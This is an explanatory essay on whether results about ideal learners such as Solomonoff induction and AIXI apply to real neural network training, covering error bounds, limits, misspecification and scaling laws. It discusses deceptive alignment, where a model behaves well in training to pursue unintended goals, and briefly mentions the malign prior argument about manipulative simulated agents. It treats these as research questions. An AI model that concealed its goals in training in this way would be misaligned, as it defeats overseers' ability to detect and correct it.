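# Do conclusions about ideal learners with unlimited data and computation hold for real neural network training?

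## What does an ideal learner with unlimited computation do?

Solomonoff induction, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, is a mathematical ideal of learning from data. The learner treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of what it has seen, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts what comes next by a weighted average over all of them. No computer can run it. Some arguments about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) nevertheless start from this ideal learner, or from a model trained to a perfect optimum, and draw conclusions about the neural networks that companies actually train. Those networks have limited data and computation, and their training stops while some error remains. Whether the conclusions carry over depends first on what the ideal learner does and which of its resources are really unlimited.

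### Hypotheses as programs

Any learner needs some preference among explanations before the data arrive. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show why with a puzzle in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns whole numbers in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and the learner must predict its output for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they divide evenly among the nineteen possible answers. A learner that began by treating all functions as equally likely has therefore learned nothing about the output for 0.

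Most people would guess 0, because the function that returns its own input seems the natural one. But the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 also fits the three observations, and it gives 9 instead. The choice between the two functions therefore depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. A learner cannot get its first bias from experience with earlier problems, because the same counting argument applies to the series of problems.

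Solomonoff chose program length as the bias. A hypothesis here is anything that assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given the observations so far. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give the examples of a coin and a deck of cards. The hypothesis that a coin is fair gives heads probability one half, whatever came before. The hypothesis that a deck is in a certain order gives probability one to a single card at each draw. A program can compute either set of probabilities, so a program can serve as the hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter think that restricting hypotheses to programs excludes almost nothing, since every physical system we know of follows computable rules. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, replies that this is still an assumption about the world, and is hard to evaluate.

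Simplicity can be measured by program length. A one-line loop can print a string of one thousand 9s, while the shortest program that prints a random thousand-digit number has to contain more or less the whole number. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine, which is a computer able to run any program. Changing the machine shifts K by at most a constant. For a hypothesis μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

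Solomonoff induction starts by giving each hypothesis μ a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. These starting weights are called the universal prior. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so a 10-bit hypothesis starts with roughly one part in a thousand and a 100-bit hypothesis with less than one part in 10^30. Every hypothesis gets some weight, however long its program, and the weights add up to at most one. Running a universal machine on random coin flips instead of a chosen program gives nearly the same prior. A particular n-bit program turns up with probability 2^(−n), so most of the output comes from short programs.

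When data arrive, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales all the weights by a common factor. Hypotheses that gave the observation a higher probability gain weight relative to those that gave it a lower one. To predict the next observation, the learner averages the predictions of all hypotheses, using their current weights. Solomonoff induction consists of these two steps and a prior over programs.

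### The error bound

How well does this learner predict? Suppose that a source μ generates the data, and that some program computes μ's probabilities. At each step, take the probability that the learner gives to each possible symbol, subtract the true probability and square the difference. Add up the squares over all symbols and all time steps, and average over the sequences that μ might generate. Writing ξ for the learner's weighted average, the result is

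Σ over steps t of E[ Σ over symbols a of ( μ(a | past) − ξ(a | past) )² ] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2.

The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so for a source with a 100-bit program, the total squared error over an infinite future is at most about 69. If the symbols are only 0 and 1, a prediction that misses the true probability by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total. On average, the learner can therefore miss by 0.1 or more at most about 3,500 times. After that, its predictions are close to those of someone who knew the source all along. Some versions of the theorem add a constant that depends on the machine. Solomonoff published the first bound of this kind 14 years after the original proposal, as Hutter (1999) recounts in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

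The proof is short, and worth following because later arguments reuse its parts. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, gives it for any weighted average of hypotheses. The average is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of those terms belongs to the true source. So for every string x of observations,

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

The learner never gives the data less than this fraction of the probability that the true source gives them.

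The log loss of a prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A prediction that gave the outcome probability one half has a log loss of one bit, and one that gave it one quarter has a log loss of two bits. Over a whole string, the losses add up to minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave the string. Taking logarithms of the inequality above therefore shows that the learner's total log loss exceeds that of the true source by at most K(μ) bits. This excess is called the learner's regret.

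The last step converts the bound on log loss into a bound on squared error. The regret, averaged over the sequences that μ generates, is the relative entropy, or KL divergence. Total squared error is at most ln 2 times this divergence in bits, an inequality that Li and Teng (2026) restate in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Since the regret is at most K(μ) bits, the total squared error is at most K(μ) · ln 2.

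The middle step is in one way stronger than the final theorem. Sterkenburg shows that the bound on regret holds on every finite sequence and against every predictor in the pool, with no assumption about where the data come from. Even if an adversary chose the observations one by one, the learner would lose at most K bits more than any computable predictor whose program is K bits long. The learner might predict badly, but then so would the computable predictors with short programs.

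The theorem's argument works for any starting weights that give the true source a weight above zero. If that weight is w, the regret is at most log₂(1/w) bits. Simplicity only determines which sources get the small bounds, so the theorem doesn't prove that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Hutter still argues that 2^(−K) is the best choice of weights, while Sterkenburg doubts that Occam's razor helps explain why the method predicts well. The dispute matters for alignment because arguments there usually rely much more on the preference for short programs than on the error bound. The bound leaves open what that preference has to do with neural networks.

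The bound also holds for any finite amount of data, because Hutter's theorem covers the first n observations for every n. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025), an essay that connects the theory of neural networks with algorithmic information theory, lists as an advantage of Solomonoff induction that it "does not rely on asymptotically infinite data". So the fact that real data are finite is not a good reason to dismiss a conclusion about the ideal learner.

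Even so, the bound is not informative at every amount of data. With binary symbols, the squared error at a single step cannot exceed 2. For a source whose shortest program has a million bits, the bound is about 693,000. The total error over the first 346,000 observations could not exceed that even if every prediction were as wrong as possible, so the theorem holds over that stretch but provides no information. The bound also limits only the total error, not when the errors occur. Rathmanner and Hutter note that a source may produce a long simple sequence and then switch to something complicated. K(μ) includes the complexity of the switch, so the bound allows for the errors that follow, but the learner may have no warning of them.

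Solomonoff induction assumes unlimited computation. The learner runs all programs, including those that never finish, and no general procedure can identify which ones those are. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable method can do equally well. For any computable predictor, we can build an infinite sequence by computing, at each step, the probabilities it gives to 0 and 1, then choosing a symbol to which it gave no more than one half. Since the predictor is computable, so is the sequence, and some program therefore predicts it perfectly, while the original predictor loses at least one bit at every step.

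A computer can approximate the ideal learner by running more programs for longer. The approximations converge to the ideal learner's prediction, but we can't tell at any stage how close they are. One response is to use a speed prior, which penalises programs for running time as well as length. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) follows an earlier proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber and defines a version in which a program's weight is 2^(−length) divided by its running time. Doubling the running time therefore halves a program's weight, as does adding one bit of length.

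### Two hypotheses and thirty bits

Suppose the shortest program for hypothesis A is 100 bits long and the shortest for hypothesis B is 130 bits. The prior then favours A by 2^30 to 1, or about a billion to one, but data can overturn these odds.

Data that bear on the question quickly outweigh even prior odds of a billion to one. Suppose that B predicts each observation one bit better than A, meaning that B gives twice as much probability to what actually happens. Each observation then halves the odds in favor of A, so the two hypotheses are level after 30 observations, and B leads by about a thousand to one after 40. With an advantage of a tenth of a bit per observation, B needs 300 observations to draw level.

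Suppose instead that A and B give the same probabilities to everything observed so far. Each observation then multiplies both weights by the same number, so the odds stay at 2^30 to 1 no matter how many observations there are. More data of this kind can eliminate other hypotheses, but only an observation to which A and B assign different probabilities can change the odds between them.

Suppose a learner has only these two hypotheses, B is the true source, and the observation that distinguishes them finally arrives. Each hypothesis is certain of a different outcome. The learner wrongly gives A's outcome a probability of about 0.999999999, incurs about 30 bits of log loss in a single step, drops A, and makes no further mistakes. With B as the true source, the bound allows a total squared error of about 90, and this mistake uses only 2 of it. The guarantee therefore permits a learner to be almost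 certain and wrong the first time two hypotheses make different predictions. This is a serious limitation when that one error could be catastrophic, though it hardly matters when the error would do little harm.

### Why alignment writers use the ideal learner

Neural network training looks quite different on the surface. A network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. A loss function measures how badly the network does on its training data. For a language model, which learns to predict text, the usual loss is the log loss described above, applied to the next piece of text. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly changing the parameters by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates that direction from a random batch of the data at each step.

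This procedure doesn't list programs or weigh them by length. Yet a network, like every learner, has an inductive bias, which comes from its design, the starting values of its parameters and the training method. Hubinger (2022) gives a simple example in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk first given at the AI company Anthropic. In it, a network learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and then the colours are swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape work equally well in training, but according to Hubinger, the network consistently sorts by colour.

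The same problem arises with higher stakes when the rules are a model's goals. Hubinger's concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training as a means to goals the training did not intend. Such a model and one that really has the intended goals are training-equivalent, meaning that they behave identically on all the training data but may differ elsewhere. This is the case where A and B agree on every observation. If training favours the model with the shorter program, we get that model, and more data on which both behave alike will not change the result.

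Most of the argument depends on that "if". Hubinger considers two scenarios and leans slightly towards the one in which training searches for the simplest model that fits the data. In the other, the result depends on the route that training takes. Hubinger also admits that researchers do not understand the inductive biases of machine learning very well. The ideal learner is appealing in these circumstances because it turns a vague question about which models training favours into a question about numbers of bits, which researchers can at least try to estimate.

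There are also more principled reasons to expect a connection. Li and Teng describe one, which goes back to earlier work on learning to learn. Suppose each training sequence comes from a source chosen at random according to some prior, and a sufficiently flexible network reaches the lowest possible average log loss. Its predictions are then exactly the Bayesian average over sources with that prior. If the prior is the universal prior, the network performs Solomonoff induction. The network does its Bayesian updating as it reads a new sequence, with its parameters fixed. However, this result assumes perfect optimisation, and ordinary training text does not come from randomly chosen programs.

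In *Proof idea*, an earlier sketch of the same project, Bushnaq (2025) places the connection in the training process. On this account, Bayesian learning over the parameters of a recurrent network (one that feeds its own results back in as it runs) is equivalent to a form of Solomonoff induction restricted to programs of limited length, running time and memory. Gradient descent is then a "cheap bargain bin" approximation of that Bayesian learning. Arguments about which goals a model acquires in training need this kind of connection. Li and Teng's result is about what an optimal network computes when it reads a sequence, and we can't use it alone to predict which of two networks that are equivalent in training gradient descent will find.

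Ebtekar and colleagues make a more modest case. They say there is only preliminary evidence that modern systems resemble universal induction, and they leave open whether the bias of real networks extends to all short programs. But they expect the ideal to be a useful baseline for understanding departures from it, and they think models of agents built on it can help people identify safety risks before they occur.

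Sterkenburg is not persuaded by the idea of approximating Solomonoff induction. Any computable learning method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and set of limits, so we learn nothing about a method by calling it one. No computable approximation succeeds on all computable sources, which is the property that made the ideal learner attractive. Calling a network an approximation therefore doesn't show that it has the ideal learner's guarantees. The objection still allows a narrower claim, that training tends to prefer solutions with short programs on some reasonable choice of machine. Experiments on actual networks can count for or against this claim.

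Even if the claim is true, a training run still differs from the ideal learner because it ends with one setting of the parameters, while the ideal learner keeps every hypothesis that the data have not ruled out. In the example above, the ideal learner kept B at a billionth of A's weight, which was enough for it to recover after a single mistake. If the trained network computes only A, it needs further training to bring B back.

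## Which limit is meant, and when does it describe a finite run?

Solomonoff induction has unlimited computation and a hypothesis for every program, but its error bound holds after any number of observations. Other arguments about alignment start from a different ideal, a network trained until no change to its parameters would lower its loss. Each ideal removes different limitations of real training, so a conclusion that holds for one may fail for the other. Five limits come up often, and writers tend to run them together:

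- Unlimited data: the learner sees as many examples as we like, all from the same source.
- Unlimited computation: the learner can run any program, or continue any search, for as long as it takes.
- Unlimited model size: the learner's stock of hypotheses grows until some hypothesis comes as close as we like to any possible source.
- Minimal loss: training finds the parameters with the lowest loss that the model can reach on its training data.
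- Full coverage: the training examples include every situation the model will ever meet. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave, would approach this limit if it could go on forever.

### One puzzle, five limits

In the puzzle, an unknown function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range. The learner has seen the outputs for 4, 8 and 11, and has to predict the output for 0. The puzzle is small enough to take each limit separately.

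If the examples only include the inputs 4, 8 and 11, then 19^16 functions still fit after a million examples, the same number as after one example of each. Full coverage takes only 19 examples, one for each input. Only one function then fits, so the learner needs no inductive bias to find it. A huge dataset can therefore have worse coverage than a tiny one.

Minimal loss doesn't determine the output for 0 either. The function that returns its input and the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 both have zero error on the three examples, but they give different outputs for 0. A learner with unlimited computation could list every function that fits, but the list would give it no reason to pick one.

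Now suppose the learner considers only straight lines, functions of the form ax + b. Ebtekar and colleagues count 361 of them. If the true function is the cubic, no line agrees with it on more than three of the 19 inputs, because the difference between the cubic and a line is another cubic, which has at most three zeros. Even with full coverage, endless data, time to test every line and the lowest loss a line can reach, this learner will be wrong on at least 16 of the 19 inputs.

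Only a larger class of functions would help. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, and the true function is one of them. But a learner with time to test 1,000 functions can test all the lines but less than one percent of the larger class. The learner is now limited by computation instead of model size. The word "underfit" covers both cases, so it helps to say each time which one was the limit.

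### The closest wrong model

A learning problem is realizable when the true source of the data is among the learner's hypotheses. Solomonoff's error bound assumes this, as do the familiar theorems showing that a Bayesian learner finds the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens when the assumption fails. With more data, the learner's weights still concentrate on some of its hypotheses, typically those closest to the truth in KL divergence, the average extra log loss. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a result of this kind for very large classes of hypotheses.

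Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a learner considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 50 percent or that it is 90 percent. Compared with predicting from the true probability, the fair-coin hypothesis has an average log loss about 0.03 bits per toss higher, and the other about 0.45 bits higher. Each toss therefore moves the odds towards the fair coin by 0.42 bits on average. After 100 tosses the odds in its favour are typically around 2^42 to 1, and the learner is practically certain of something false. Its excess loss keeps growing by about 29 bits per thousand tosses for as long as the tosses continue. With Solomonoff induction, the total excess loss would have a fixed upper bound.

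If two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the weights may never settle. Suppose the coin is fair and the learner's two hypotheses are that the chance of heads is 25 percent or 75 percent. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75 percent and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 10,000 tosses a gap of 100 is ordinary and gives odds of more than 10^47 to 1. But the gap keeps returning to zero and changing sign, so the learner forever swings between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. Berk gives an example in which the weights have no limit in any sense.

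A language model with a fixed number of parameters almost certainly cannot compute the exact probabilities of human text. Even with unlimited data, training would at best find the network of that size that comes closest to them. The claim that a model learns the true source given enough data therefore also requires unlimited model size.

### The order of the limits

When two quantities both grow without limit, the result can depend on which grows first. For example, the fraction m/(m + n) tends to 1 if m grows while n stays fixed, and to 0 if n grows while m stays fixed. Its value "when m and n are infinite" is therefore undefined unless we specify how they grow.

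If the amount of data grows first, the learner reaches the model of each size that is closest to the target, and these models improve as we then allow larger ones. If model size grows first while the data stay fixed, the learner reaches zero training loss, but many different functions fit the data equally well. Its inductive bias determines which of them it learns, and therefore what it predicts for inputs outside the training data.

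The order of the limits matters even more for computation and data. If a computable approximation of Solomonoff induction runs more programs for longer on a fixed string of observations, its prediction approaches that of the ideal learner. If the data grow only after computation has gone to its limit, total error stays under the ideal learner's bound. But if we fix the computation first, the approximation is an ordinary computable predictor, and by Putnam's argument there is some computable sequence that it never learns to predict, however much data it sees. Before the limit, a longer computation can also give a worse estimate than a shorter one.

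Companies usually raise data, model size and computation together, so neither order of limits describes their training runs by itself. Which limit comes closer depends on how the quantities compare in a given run.

Order also matters for the choice of universal machine, on which all program lengths depend. Sterkenburg notes that if we first fix two machines and then consider longer and longer strings, the two complexities per symbol converge. For example, a fixed difference of 1,000 bits is a thousandth of a bit per symbol over a million symbols. But the difference can be arbitrarily large if we choose the machines after fixing the string.

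Alignment arguments often compare particular hypotheses, so the choice of machine can change their conclusions. In the earlier example, hypothesis A had a 100-bit program and hypothesis B a 130-bit program. On another machine, B's program may be the shorter one. If so, and if A and B give the same probabilities to all the training data, ideal learners built on the two machines will favour different hypotheses, however much of this data they see. The constant that is negligible in theorems about long strings therefore determines which hypothesis each learner favours.

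### Small departures with large effects

To test whether a limit is a good approximation, applied mathematicians usually take a problem they can solve exactly, add a complication of size ε, and study what happens as ε shrinks towards zero.

In a regular perturbation problem, a small departure from the limit has a small effect on the solution. The equation x² + εx − 1 = 0 has solutions 1 and −1 when ε is 0, and about 0.995 and −1.005 when ε is 0.01, so setting ε to 0 gives nearly the right answer.

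In a singular perturbation problem, any departure from the limit, however small, changes the outcome qualitatively. The equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 has one solution, 1, when ε is zero. It has two when ε is 0.01, at about 0.99 and −101, and two when ε is 0.001, at about 0.999 and −1,001. As ε shrinks, the extra solution moves further from zero, and it disappears only when ε is exactly zero.

Fluid flow is the classic physical example of a limit that leaves out an effect present in every real case. Air has very little viscosity, and in a theory that sets it to zero, air slides freely along a wing. With any viscosity at all, the air touching the wing moves with it, and a thin boundary layer forms where the air's speed changes sharply. Lower viscosity makes the layer thinner but doesn't remove it, and engineers who leave it out get the drag on the wing badly wrong. Critics and defenders of the malign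 prior argument (that the universal prior gives weight to simulated agents who predict well in order to manipulate whoever uses the prior) disagree about whether the limit it relies on has the same problem.

A comparison of two hypotheses can be singular too. If A and B make exactly the same predictions, A keeps its 30-bit lead forever, but even a tiny steady advantage for B eventually overturns it. At a millionth of a bit per observation, B needs about 30 million observations to erase the lead. For any fixed amount of data, A therefore stays ahead if B's advantage is small enough.

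Anyone who argues from exact equivalence in training therefore has to multiply the remaining difference per observation by the number of observations and compare the product with the gap in the prior. For an ideal learner with ten trillion observations, a difference of three trillionths of a bit per observation would close a gap of 30 bits. We can't safely assume that gradient descent responds to differences that small. If it doesn't, A wins because of some feature of gradient descent that is not part of the argument about the ideal learner.

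### Approximation and idealization

*Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) draws a distinction from the philosophy of science that helps to say what an ideal learner is being used for. An approximation is an inexact description of the thing under study. An idealization is a separate system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe that thing inexactly. For example, the formula "speed equals gravity times time" is an approximation for the first moments of a stone's fall through air. An imaginary stone that falls through a vacuum and obeys the formula exactly is an idealization.

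Not every approximation can be turned into an idealization, and Norton uses three shapes to show how this can fail. A sphere of radius 1 can be stretched into a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. As the capsule gets longer, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2. An infinite cylinder of the same radius also has the ratio 2, so it is a good idealization of a long capsule.

As a sphere's radius grows, its ratio of surface area to volume, which is 3 divided by the radius, tends to zero. Zero is a good approximation of the ratio for large spheres, but it is not the ratio of any ideal object. There is no infinite sphere, since all its points would have to be infinitely far from its centre.

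The last shape is a sphere stretched in one direction into an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid gets longer, its ratio tends to 3π/4, or about 2.36, but its shape tends to an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio of a very long ellipsoid would therefore give a value about 15 percent too low, and making the ellipsoid even longer would not remove the error.

Whether Solomonoff induction describes its computable approximations well depends on the property in question. On any fixed string, the approximations' predictions converge to its own, so it accurately describes an approximation that is given enough computation, as in the capsule example. But every computable approximation fails on some computable sequence, while Solomonoff induction fails on none, and more computation never narrows this difference. In this respect it resembles the ellipsoid. Norton makes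 the same point with a clay brick, which is a fair model of how a wooden block stacks but a poor model of how it floats. It is therefore more useful to ask whether Solomonoff induction is a good model of neural network training for the property a particular argument relies on than whether it is a good model in general.

If loss falls towards some floor as networks grow, the floor is a useful approximation to the loss of very large networks. But this doesn't imply that there is a "perfectly trained model" at the floor whose goals or internal workings we can reason about.

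### What long-run convergence leaves open

A learner that converges in the long run can behave in any way in the short run. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates the problem with a string of zeros. Most people expect another zero, and in an ordinary programming language the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. On a machine with different basic operations, the second program can be the shorter one. A learner that uses such a machine will eventually predict correctly, but the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee sensible predictions after ten observations.

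The period before a limit result applies can also be long. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a universal prior remains universal when mixed with any computable source in almost any proportion. For example, a new prior could give 99.9 percent of its weight to the hypothesis "a thousand zeros, then ones forever" and 0.1 percent to an ordinary universal prior. After a thousand zeros, the learner gives at least 99.9 percent probability to the next bit being a one. If it is a zero instead, that hypothesis is ruled out, and from then on the learner predicts exactly as it would with the ordinary prior alone.

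The mixing reduced the weight of every other hypothesis by a factor of 1,000, so it adds only about ten bits to the learner's guaranteed maximum regret. Ten bits is little over an infinite future, yet the mixing let us dictate a confident prediction at a time we chose. We can use the same method to shape the prior almost as we like over all strings of a chosen length. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend universal induction, accept this result.

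Defenders can answer that the convergence is at least fast. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, measure the error of a prediction by the Hellinger distance, which is the sum over symbols of the squared difference between the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities. Predicting heads with 80 percent probability when the coin is fair gives a distance of about 0.1. For a source with a starting weight of 2^(−100), the expected number of errors at least that large is at most 693, and the chance of 893 or more is below one in 20,000.

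These guarantees hold for finite stretches of data, but like the bound on squared error, they are weak when the starting weight is small. The objection therefore has little force for a simple source on a reasonable machine, but a great deal for complicated sources.

The problem is worse for a learner that acts. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, combines a universal prior over environments with a rule for choosing the actions that have the highest expected reward. For prediction, changing the machine adds at most a constant to the total loss. No such theorem is known for AIXI, and Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of universal prior can make the agent go badly wrong. They take any computable way of behaving and define an environment that looks normal as long as the agent keeps to it, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They then build a universal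 prior that puts most of its weight on this environment.

With one setting of the construction, the agent assigns a probability of about 99 percent to the punishing environment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent expects a reward of less than 0.01 from deviating, and it obeys as long as it expects more than that from obeying. Because it never deviates, it never observes anything that would distinguish the punishing environment from a normal one, and the weights it assigns to them don't change. In a prediction task, such an agent could keep getting one bit in three right, when random guessing would get one in two.

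Forced exploration is the usual remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts on it for a while. But according to Leike and Hutter, one agent with a proven guarantee must sometimes explore by taking actions that it rates as very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

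Leike and Hutter agree that their perverse machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They discuss Markus Müller's attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the ranking he was looking for does not exist. We could require short translation programs to and from some reference machine, but then we would have to choose the reference machine. Requiring a short program in only one direction is a very weak constraint, because ordinary programs need only about 7 extra bits to run on the perverse machine just described.

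### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction have one standard answer to the worry about machines and another to the worry that the method is not computable. Neth argues that they can't use both answers.

Differences due to the choice of machine disappear as the data grows. Any universal prior gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any other universal prior gives it, so two such priors agree on which events have probability zero. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that, as two learners with these priors see more of the same data, their probabilities for all future events approach each other, with probability one.

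"With probability one" allows exceptions. Hutter and Muchnik construct a universal prior whose predictions never converge to the true probabilities on a particular sequence, even though that sequence passes every computable test of randomness. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends the construction to a wider range of sources. All such sequences together have probability zero, so they are no reason to worry about a training run. Neth observes that Bayesian convergence theorems in general have exceptions of this kind.

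A universal prior isn't computable, but we can approximate it with a computable one, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. By Putnam's argument, however, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may disagree about which sequences have probability zero, and then the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins doesn't apply.

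Neth gives a simple example of two computable priors that disagree in this way. One treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin, and the other is certain that every bit is zero. If only zeros ever appear, the fair-coin learner still gives the next zero a probability of one half forever. It also gives probability zero to the event that every future bit is zero, while the other learner gives that event probability one. This is the largest possible disagreement, and shared data never reduce it. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which says that if one prior gives positive probability to something the other rules out, it must also give positive probability to more evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

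Convergence guarantees that the choice of machine stops mattering, but only for a method that nobody can run. Approximating that method loses the guarantee, and the choice of approximation becomes another source of lasting differences.

We could allow only approximations that agree on what is impossible. But each approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, so they would all have to rule out the same computable sequences in advance. The universal prior was attractive because it ruled out none. Alternatively, as a reviewer suggested to Neth, we could treat the universal prior as the learner's real opinion and the approximation as only a tool for calculating it. Neth doubts that a person or a machine could have the universal prior as its real opinion. A physical system can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, and it is hard to see what would make some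 other prior its real one.

The dilemma removes the guarantee that computable approximations will come to agree as data grows. It doesn't imply that reasonable approximations disagree often, or that they disagree on the data we actually meet. The fair-coin prior is clearly a poor approximation. But two neural networks with different designs are also computable predictors, and the convergence of universal priors gives us no reason to expect that more data will make them behave alike. Evidence that they do would have to come from experiments on networks or theorems about them.

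### Simplicity relative to what is already available

Ebtekar and colleagues answer the objection about machines by defining simplicity relative to all the information the learner already has access to. Their universal prior measures program length from this "information vantage point", and a program can use the information without containing it.

Their example is the text of *Hamlet*. The full text is long. A compressed file is shorter, but the reader needs software to open it. A command that downloads the play is shorter still, but requires an internet connection. For someone who knows the play by heart, the title is enough. Similarly, a learner with access to a more suitable computer or programming language can switch to it with a short instruction, so starting on a clumsy machine is only a small disadvantage.

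The formal result is a bound on regret. Write q for the available information, and let p be the code of some rival predictor. On any finite data x,

loss of the universal learner with q − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x, given q) + a constant.

The quantity I is the number of bits by which access to p, in addition to q, would improve the universal learner's prediction of x. If the data are the results of 1,000 coin tosses and the rival's code contains those results, I is about 1,000 bits, and the rival may outperform the universal learner by about that much. If the code instead contains an endless string of random digits unrelated to the data, I is close to zero, whereas the older bound, which depends on the length of the rival's program, would be infinite. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create information about the data. A rival can therefore do much better than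 the universal learner only if it already contains information about the data that the learner lacks.

This is a good answer to the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary. The learner's circumstances determine the choice, so nobody has to defend it as the one true measure of simplicity. Like the older regret bound, this one holds for every finite sequence, so it doesn't depend on long-run convergence. It is also just as relative, since it guarantees only that no accessible alternative would have done much better.

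The answer doesn't resolve the other half of Neth's dilemma. Like the original, the relativized learner can't be computed, and Ebtekar and colleagues present it as an ideal for unlimited computation.

Ebtekar and colleagues' proposal changes how we should read arguments that count the bits in a model's possible goals. They suggest that for a partly trained network, the available information may include the training data or the network's own parameters. A concept that would need a long program from scratch might then need only a short pointer to something the network has already learned. Hypothesis A could be 30 bits shorter than hypothesis B for a freshly initialised network, but 30 bits longer for one already trained on most of the text on the internet.

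## How far from the limit are real training runs?

Researchers have measured how the loss of language models falls as models and datasets grow. Extrapolating these measurements gives an estimate of the limit, the loss that a model of unlimited size would reach with unlimited data. The gap between a model's loss and this limit is its reducible loss. Developers deliberately leave some of it because removing it all would cost too much.

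### Why developers stop before convergence

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word). With a fixed amount of computation, a model with ten times as many parameters can therefore be trained on only a tenth as many tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. They also found that training a very large model and stopping well before its loss levelled off worked better than using the same computation to train a smaller model until its loss levelled off.

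In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) agreed that developers should stop training early, but later than Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. For a tenfold increase in computing budget, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. They attribute part of the difference to the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters and which developers lower over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning rate schedule for every run and took losses from partway through, so they overestimated the loss that a short run would reach with a schedule matched to its length.

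To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

Even a run described as "trained to convergence" may have ended while its loss could still fall. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) reports that an automatic rule ended some runs when progress seemed to have stopped, but their losses were higher than the researchers had predicted from smaller models. When they used a rule that waited longer before stopping, the loss fell to the predicted value.

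### A formula for the remaining loss

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where L is the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens.

- E is the estimated floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even if training were perfect.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from making a finite number of updates on a finite sample of text.

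These models were trained on most of their text only once, so more data also meant more updates. The last term therefore doesn't distinguish a shortage of data from a shortage of computation.

The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the reducible loss is

406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25 nats per token.

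A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. With a reducible loss of 0.25 nats, the model typically gives the actual next token about 22 percent less probability than a predictor at the floor would. This is 0.36 bits per token, or about 360,000 bits over a million tokens of new text. Unlike the ideal learner's total, this total keeps growing as the model processes more text.

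Because the exponents are small, closing the gap takes a lot of computation. Halving the model-size term takes a model nearly 8 times larger, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as many tokens. Halving Chinchilla's reducible loss by halving both terms would therefore take about 90 times as much computation, and halving it again would multiply the computation by about 90 again.

### How certain is the floor?

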